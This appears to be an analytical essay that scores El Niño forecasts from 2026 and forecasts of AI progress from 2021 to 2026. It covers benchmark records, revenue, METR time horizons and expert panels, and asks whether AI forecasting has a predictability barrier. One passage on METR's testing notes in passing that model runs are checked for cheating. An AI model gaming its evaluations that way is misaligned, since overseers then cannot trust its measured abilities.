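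A second, less publicised change came on 10 August 2026, when the Climate Prediction Center moved the relative index to a new version of its temperature dataset because the old version was being discontinued. *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* (Null, 2026) reproduces the new official values, which lower the 1982–83 peak from 2.5 °C to 2.4 °C and the November–January 1972–73 value from 2.3 °C to 1.9 °C. Forecasters issued the April 2026 outlook before the switch, but its outcomes are now measured with the new version.

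### From La Niña to a very strong El Niño

The year began with a fading La Niña. In February, IRI's model-based forecast put the chance of El Niño at 35% for April–June and 58% for May–July. The official team was more reserved in March, when it put the chance of neutral conditions through May–July at 55%, according to the copy of its bulletin on the blog Gujarat Weather. That left El Niño with at most 45%.

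On 9 April the Climate Prediction Center ended its La Niña advisory and issued an El Niño Watch. The chances then rose quickly:

| Official outlook | El Niño in May–July | Very strong event (+2.0 °C or more) | Beyond any event since 1950 (+2.5 °C or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | at most 45% | | |
| 9 April | 61% | about 25% | |
| 14 May | 82% | at most 37% | |
| 11 June | 97% | 63% | |
| 13 August | | over 90% | 69% |
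| 8 October | | | 83% for Oct–Dec |
| 12 November | | | about 60% for Oct–Dec |

The August figures come from *El Niño is now near certain to be very strong* (2026), a summary by CVF-V20, a forum of climate-vulnerable countries.

NOAA declared El Niño on 11 June (Peck 2026, *El Nino returns, likely will intensify into a strong event this year*). The Climate Centre (2026) reported that, in the same week, Japan's meteorological agency considered El Niño to have been present since the spring, while Australia's Bureau of Meteorology expected at least a moderate event and thought a strong one possible. NOAA's declaration concerned current conditions. The Pacific did not meet the five-season rule for a full episode until the August–October value, and met it then only because the April–June value was exactly +0.5 °C.

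Forecasters wrote in April that a very strong event depended on westerly wind anomalies lasting through the summer, which was uncertain. The spring of 2014 had looked similar, with warm water below the surface and bursts of west wind, but then the winds failed. In 2026 the warmth below the surface also shrank from late April to late May, according to the Climate Prediction Center, then grew again until late July. A new pulse of warm water, the fourth since December, began moving east below the surface in June. By September WMO's *El Niño set to become very strong, raising risks of extreme weather* (2026) put the chance that El Niño would last through February at nearly 100%, the most unequivocal update the organisation had issued.

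### Were the experts more cautious than the models?

The official April forecast put the chance of El Niño in May–July at 61%, while IRI's model-based forecast, published eleven days later, put it at 88%. The gap was wider for April–June, at 20% against 70%. IRI explains such gaps by noting that forecasters may distrust models with known biases and that the models start from later data.

Most of this gap probably arises because the official percentages use the relative index and IRI's use the traditional one. For March 2026 the traditional monthly value was +0.03 °C and the relative value was −0.51 °C. From there, the ocean had to warm by about half a degree to count as El Niño for IRI and by about a full degree for the Center.

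The official strength table allows a rough conversion from the relative index to the traditional one. For May–July the Climate Prediction Center gave a 39% chance of relative values below +0.5 °C and a 5% chance of values of +1.0 °C or more, which fits a bell curve with a mean of 0.57 °C and a standard deviation of 0.26 °C. In March–May a relative value of 0.0 °C corresponded to a traditional value of +0.5 °C. If the same gap held for May–July, the forecasters' curve gave about a 99% chance of exceeding the traditional threshold of +0.5 °C, so they were at least as sure of the warming as the models were. The 99% is approximate because the percentages are rounded and the gap can drift, but it makes it hard to argue that the team lagged behind the models.

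Forecasters did express some caution in words that spring. IRI and WMO's *Likelihood increases of El Niño* (2026) both attached warnings about the spring barrier to forecasts that strongly favoured El Niño. The official percentage for May–July then rose in every bulletin until June. If the percentage usually rose like this, whether or not an El Niño followed, it would be a sign of too much caution, because a calibrated forecaster's next revision should be as likely to lower the percentage as to raise it. But the percentage has to climb to 100% before any El Niño that does arrive, so the rise in 2026 alone doesn't show that forecasters were too cautious.

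### Scoring the April forecasts

The baseline for the relative index comes from counting seasons in Null's table. From 1950 to 2025, El Niño occurred in 18% of April–June seasons and 20% of May–July seasons on that index, compared with 26% and 25% on the traditional index. The next table gives the log gain of each April forecast over these baselines. The traditional value for May–July must have passed the El Niño threshold, since the relative value was +1.0 °C and the tropics were warmer than average.

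| Season and index | Outcome | Official: chance of El Niño | Official: log gain | IRI: chance of El Niño | IRI: log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun, relative | +0.5 °C | 20% | +0.08 | 70% | +1.34 |
| Apr–Jun, traditional | +1.0 °C | 20% | −0.27 | 70% | +0.98 |
| May–Jul, relative | +1.0 °C | 61% | +1.13 | 88% | +1.49 |
| May–Jul, traditional | El Niño | 61% | +0.89 | 88% | +1.26 |

The fair comparison is to judge the official forecast on the relative index and IRI's on the traditional one. IRI's forecast does better either way, but an El Niño was easier to reach in 2026 on the traditional index.

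The April–June row is fragile because a tenth of a degree decides which forecast scores better, and the two versions of the temperature dataset can differ by several tenths for the same season. If the relative index had been +0.4 °C, the season would have counted as neutral, and the official forecast would have gained 0.37 while IRI's lost 0.61.

IRI's higher figure for May–July isn't proof of better judgement either. For forecasts of the same index, 88% has a better expected log score than 61% only if the true chance is above about 76%, and one spring isn't enough to determine the true chance.

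The clearer miss in April was about strength. Fitting a bell curve to each season of the official table gives the following:

| Season | Expected index | Standard deviation | Outcome | Distance above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Jul | 0.6 °C | 0.26 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Jun–Aug | 0.8 °C | 0.35 °C | 1.4 °C | 1.8 |
| Jul–Sep | 1.0 °C | 0.43 °C | 1.7 °C | 1.6 |
| Aug–Oct | 1.2 °C | 0.53 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.6 |

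All four outcomes lay near the 95th percentile of their forecasts. The seasons overlap and the ocean warmed once, so these results count as one miss, not four. A calibrated forecaster misses this far on the warm side in about one event out of twenty. At least one dynamical model had leaned toward more warming. *April 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), from GFDL, a NOAA laboratory, called the likelihood of a moderate-to-strong event by autumn unusually high.

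Even so, the April forecast of strength was informative. It gave a 6% chance of an August–October value of +2.0 °C or more, which had occurred once in the previous 76 years. For November–January it gave a 25% chance, about five times the historical frequency. If that season reaches +2.0 °C, as now seems very likely, the forecast's log gain over the historical frequency will be about 1.6.

### A large revision at short lead

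On 8 October the Climate Prediction Center put the chance of an El Niño stronger than any since 1950 at 54% for September–November, 83% for October–December and 70% for November–January. Five weeks later, though the index had risen, it cut the October–December figure to about 60%.

Both bulletins are consistent with the monthly values. September's value was +2.1 °C, so October and November would have had to average +2.7 °C for the September–November mean to reach +2.5 °C. October's value was +2.5 °C, which means El Niño had strengthened, but more slowly than the record required.

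A small shift in expected temperature can also change the probability by 23 percentage points if the forecast curve is narrow and centred near the threshold. Suppose the curve for October–December has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. A chance of 83% then puts its centre at 2.69 °C and a chance of 60% puts it at 2.55 °C, a difference of 0.14 °C.

There is a way to tell whether revisions are too large. If a forecaster is calibrated and gives an event the probability $p_0$ now, the squared changes in that probability, added up until the outcome is known, have an expected total of

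$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

For $p_0 = 0.83$ the total is 0.14, and the step to 0.60 contributed 0.05. That is a lot for one month but well within what a calibrated forecaster should expect. Over many events, a total persistently above the formula would mean that forecasters overreact to news, and a total persistently below it would mean that they change their forecasts too little.

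### What is open in early December

On 3 December WMO called the 2026 El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950. ABC News' *El Nino reaches record strength, will continue to bring impacts* (2026) noted that NOAA had not. The latest official value on the relative index is 2.0 °C, for August–October, compared with 2.1 °C in the same season of 1997. On the traditional index, NOAA PSL's *El Niño Index Dashboard* shows 2.46 °C for the season centred on September, against a previous high of 2.2 °C for that time of year, though from the older dataset. That is still below the 2015–16 event's peak of 2.8 °C. The choice of index may explain part of the disagreement between WMO and NOAA.

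In mid-November the Center gave a 60% chance that at least one three-month average would reach +2.5 °C. The weekly value was 2.4 °C at the end of November. If November as a whole averages about that, December would have to reach about 2.6 °C for October–December to average 2.5 °C. The subsurface warmth that feeds the surface has been decreasing since mid-October. The 60% therefore looks somewhat high, though this calculation is only a guide because the monthly and weekly readings come from a different dataset than the official seasonal values. The Center's next bulletin is due on 10 December.

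## Forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out, 2021 to 2026

AI forecasters have no archive like IRI's, in which the same groups forecast the same index every month. Their record consists of a handful of contests and surveys since 2021, each with its own questions, dates and participants. Few earlier forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviews AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

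### Exam scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool the system. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and they gave probability distributions as well as single numbers.

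| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH record was 6.9% when they made their forecasts. Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised it to 50.3%. Its developers published the result on 30 June, the last day that counted. If they had published a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

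Hypermind's forecasters earned only about $20 per question on average, and the platform limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt therefore also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on width. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026, so better pay and a better interface don't seem to have been enough to make the forecast accurate.

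Forecasts for later years were also too low. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2025 was 52% on MATH, but the best score had already reached 94.8% by 1 January 2025, according to the resolution of Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above their whole distribution. They had a month more information than he did, and he had already said publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two published techniques should give 74.2%.

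He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the AI experts and the superforecasters (generalists with a strong past record) from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The tournament had asked about 2024, so its results were not yet known. He judged its two groups by the chance Metaculus users gave, in August 2023, that the 2024 records would pass each group's 95th percentile. That chance should be about 5% if a group's forecasts are sound. Metaculus users put it at 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and at 15% and 30% for the AI experts.

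*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls Metaculus and Steinhardt the "best calibrated" in this contest. Two results are far too few to establish calibration, and Steinhardt was ranking a contest he had competed in. L'Heureux's reader learned the same lesson about sample size from a single La Niña. Unlike El Niño forecasters, participants in an AI contest may also already know the result. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that he had sat out the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

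### The 2022 tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, and they answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

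| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU record | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Record on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Improvements in the same language models lay behind all four events, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters would have given all four happening a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. If a single cause had determined all four, the chance would have been that of the least likely event, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Under either assumption, the outcome surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more.

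The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Climate models similarly failed to beat ENSO-CLIPER,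 a simple statistical model. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where every record rose.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so on average they thought AI would progress much faster than the tournament's superforecasters did.

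| Benchmark | Record at the start, after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
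| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but clearly too low on Cybench. Some participants argued that its tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from earlier scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Participants overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because companies compete on it and partly because scores on other tests had risen quickly once they reached the middle of the range.

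The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score rose from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

The measurements are also less reliable than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the participants had in effect forecast scores on a different test.

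Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the participants' 80% intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected of well-calibrated forecasts. But fewer than 40% of participants gave a usable interval, and the average depends on only five outcomes.

Participants did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) to reach $16 billion by December 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast. The survey gave participants a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If participants multiplied the starting value by a growth rate, as many of their written explanations suggest, about half the miss came from the outdated starting value, which was too low by a factor of 1.36. The rest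 came from underestimating growth by a factor of 1.40, since they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold and it grew 4.8-fold.

They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' danger at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, but a single 30% event happening is weak evidence of that.

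### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters, but the scores she forecast for 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had made that forecast a week before o3 was announced. She had expected revenue of $17 billion.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which required the horizon to double about every five months. Her median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion.

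Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval. In March, Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her median forecast of 24 hours was no longer plausible. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured, because METR was running out of hard tasks.

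If her beliefs in January followed a bell curve on the logarithm of the horizon, her percentiles of 15, 24 and 40 hours would leave only about a 1% chance of passing 100 hours. Within about seven weeks, her central guess had moved to a value that this curve made very unlikely. The question stays open until 31 December.

In January she had also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones at about 20%. She scored them on 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

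| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | not done |
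| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a named classic | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | arguable |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. In July several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. It is arguable whether the forecast about a journal paper came true. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves.

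She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks supports this less clearly. Her percentages imply five tasks done by the end of the year, four easy and one hard. About 60% of the period had passed, so at an even pace three should have been done. She counted two as done, one as probable and one as arguable, so her conclusion depends on how close to completion she thought the remaining tasks were. She also relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, for the scoring. Fable rated it probable that an AI had organised a birthday party without anybody reporting it. Sol did not, and she leaned towards Sol's answer.

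Cotra warned against concluding too much from the tasks, because she had chosen ones that are easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI than most work.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the closest equivalent in AI forecasting to regular seasonal climate outlooks. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. About once a month, it surveys AI scientists, economists, people from the industry, superforecasters and members of the public.

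The survey's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question about the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five of fifteen problems, so the 95% interval is wide, at about 12% to 62%. The problem set also changes each quarter, which may be why other accounts report a different record.

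In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left.

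The two medians are about what a trend line would have given. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days over six years, and every 143 days for the 2024 models. From 1.5 hours on 20 April, these doubling times give 3.5 and 5.2 hours on 31 December. The panel's forecast therefore matched the slower trend, but from a starting value that was soon out of date. From 3.1 hours on 8 May, the same doubling times give about 7 and 10 hours.

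The panel expected growth to slow later. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even the slower trend from the old starting value would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts may still be right about a slowdown, but they didn't expect one before the end of 2026.

Almost none of the forecasts from the newer waves can be scored yet. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, included a question about when American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains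 that this didn't count because the company had already released them. The tenth wave's questions, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, are mostly about 2030 or later and cover topics such as life expectancy and economic growth.

### Which way the errors went

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the forecasting panel, found that he had underestimated progress too. The outcomes fell within his intervals for three of his five panel forecasts, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress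 than occurred.

Part of this pattern comes from scoring forecasts before their end date. A benchmark record can only rise, so if it passes a year-end median in May, it is clear in May that the forecast was too low. If the record is going to fall short, nobody can be sure until 31 December. The same holds for forecasts of when something will happen, since early arrivals get scored first. Halfway through, a larger share of the scored forecasts will therefore have been too slow than at the end. Cotra's March revision, the eighth wave and much of Todd's evidence are open to this objection.

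Forecasts for fixed dates that have since passed also tended to be too low. In June 2022, three of four results were above Hypermind's forecasts. In the tournament, all three benchmark records were higher than most participants expected. In the 2025 survey, four of five results were above the median forecast, but two of them only by a tiny margin. The claim that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is therefore well supported for 2022 to 2024 but weakly supported for 2025, at least for the people who chose to answer that survey.

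The bullish AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress that year had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

These contests also provide few independent tests, because a few releases account for most of the large misses, above all Minerva in 2022 and the Mythos preview in 2026. A forecaster who failed to anticipate one of these releases would have been wrong on several benchmarks at once.

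### Does the error grow with lead time?

El Niño forecasts are usually less accurate at longer lead times. The 2021 Hypermind forecasts allow a rough check of whether the same holds for AI, because the same people forecast scores on one benchmark, MATH, at several lead times. They expected 12.7% after ten months, 21% after 22 months and 52% after 46 months. The results were 50.3%, 69.6% and at least 94.8%, so the forecasts were 38, 49 and at least 43 points too low. Most of the error appeared in the first year, when the forecasters missed Minerva, and it changed little afterwards, partly because a score can't exceed 100%.

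Counting in time instead of points makes the long-range forecasts look much worse:

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% on MATH | Hypermind, August 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 |
| A major unsolved mathematical problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |
| About 95% on FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | 2030 | September 2026 |
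| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median panel expert, late 2025 | end of 2030 | within weeks |

Todd gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027 of solving a mathematics problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven problems with a million-dollar reward each. He thought that answering hard questions with known answers might be much easier than finding something new. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

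All four milestones in the table arrived earlier than forecast, so the table can't show how often long-range forecasts are too slow. It does show that when a forecaster expects slow growth over many years, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the date.

Forecasts a year ahead have a better record. Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 and most of the medians for 2025 were good. But the 2021 forecasters missed badly at ten months, and most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months arrived within three weeks. Accuracy depended on whether a large jump in capability came between the forecast and the result, which is more likely with a longer lead time. The good one-year forecasts also came from people who had recently been surprised and had adjusted for it, so experience may explain part of the difference.

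### Benchmarks and effects on the world

Cotra noted that her errors for 2025 ran opposite to the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness. Her forecasts were too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. The survey's median participant was also much closer on benchmarks than on revenue.

Revenue has continued to exceed forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and that the two had passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

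Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where the safe guess was that little would change. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Their success resembles that of the simple rules in the 2022 tournament, and it is weak evidence that these forecasters could foresee a change.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, economics and culture, because extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart works for capabilities but often misleads elsewhere. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions held up much better than its political and cultural ones. The public-concern forecast for 2025, which was three times too high, fits that view. The revenue forecasts fit it less well,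 since revenue has been growing along a steep trend and forecasters assumed a slower one. Epoch AI suggests a simpler reason for the gap, that forecasters have far less good data on real-world effects than on benchmark scores.

### What the medians leave out

Most of this record consists of medians. A well-calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time, so one median that proves too low is almost no evidence of poor forecasting. How unlikely the forecaster considered the result depends on the rest of the distribution. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both give a median of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026, one with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 5.1 hours and the other with an interval of 1.5 to 7.5. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale and the result is eight hours, the first forecaster gave a result at least that high about a 1 in 300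 chance, and the second about 1 in 12. Comparing their medians would not distinguish these forecasters, but a proper scoring rule would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave gives quartiles for when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but only medians for the year-end forecasts. A group's median is also a poor guide to what its members think possible. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

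A forecast with an interval is easier to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a trend in scores on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters at predicting events. The trend line put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was about four months before the projected date but well inside the interval.

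Some answers also need to be read with the exact question in mind. The panelists' median forecast of 80% for artificial general intelligence before 2100 is the probability that more than half the panel will agree it exists, so it is a forecast of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after readers objected to how it had presented the answers to a question of this kind.

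Where the same people also gave intervals on the same questions, the intervals suggest that the main problem lies outside the benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, only 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the actual result, as did 73% of those for public concern. Respondents were too confident that revenue would grow slowly, and their medians alone would not have shown how confident they were.

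## Whether AI forecasting has a predictability barrier

ENSO forecasts lose skill when they cross the northern spring. This is a predictability barrier, a phase that forecasters can recognise in advance and that lowers the skill of any forecast that crosses it. AI forecasts have also failed badly at certain moments, but a few bad misses don't amount to a barrier. If AI forecasting has one, errors should do more than grow with lead time. Of two forecasts with the same lead time, the one that crosses the phase should do worse, and skill should recover afterwards.

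The phase has to be recognisable on the day of the forecast. Suppose an analyst sorts past AI forecasts by whether a surprisingly strong model came out before the target date. The forecasts followed by a surprise will have larger errors even if surprises occur at random, because the sorting picks out the forecasts that went wrong. Climate researchers don't have this problem because they know in advance when spring will come.

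The error of a trend forecast has several parts. Let $x$ be the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon, so that one unit is one doubling. A forecaster who starts from $\hat x$, expects $\hat g$ doublings a month and looks $L$ months ahead will miss by

$$e = (x - \hat x) + L\,(g - \hat g) + J$$

where $x$ and $g$ are the true starting value and pace, and $J$ is the sum of any jumps on the way. An unmeasured model makes the starting value wrong. A new training method adds a jump or changes the pace. AI that speeds up AI research makes the pace itself accelerate.

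Forecast accuracy also recovers differently for AI. The ENSO index keeps returning to zero, so a forecast issued in August can be inaccurate for spring but more accurate for the following summer. An AI record never falls, so a forecast that misses a jump stays wrong for every later date, unless the jump only brought forward progress that the old trend would have reached anyway. Accuracy therefore recovers mostly in forecasts issued after the phase.

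### Models waiting to be measured

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and METR published the model's time horizon on 8 May. On 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began forecasting the year-end record from a stated 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, when the true value was at least 3.1 hours. The panel therefore started about one doubling too low, which is five to seven months of progress at the doubling times Kwa and colleagues estimated.

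Part of this gap is testing time. METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, then checks for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR publishes results only after a model is public, and it leaves some models out. It published Claude Opus 4.6's horizon 15 days after the model's release and Mythos Preview's 31 days after its announcement. When METR added Mythos Preview, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

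Panel members could have known that 1.5 hours was out of date, because Anthropic had published test results with the announcement. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one reader converted the model's score on a set of software problems into a horizon 5.7 times that of Opus 4.6. Another objected that the conversion depended on the highest score the test allows, which nobody knew. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) used a broader index to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours, about seven times that of Opus 4.6.

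These estimates pointed in the right direction but overshot. Multiplying the 1.5-hour record by 5.7 gives about 8.5 hours, which is further in doublings from METR's 3.1 hours than the outdated record was. But METR's figure may be too low for the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger one that partners received in April, and METR labels its result "early".

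Forecasters in April 2026 were in a similar position to El Niño researchers in 1982, who had scattered ship reports and no good way to judge them. But the AI company already has the missing information. Publishing it faster, or asking panelists to estimate the current value before they forecast the future one, would remove part of the error.

Anyone can recognise the gap by seeing that a company has announced a model METR hasn't measured. Otherwise, the gap is more like a data delay than the spring barrier. It makes a forecast wrong by the same number of doublings at every lead time, so it matters most, relative to other errors, at short lead times.

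### A change of training method

In late 2024, AI companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The companies trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI announced one of them, o3, while the 2025 survey was open, and the median FrontierMath forecast went from too low to slightly too high.

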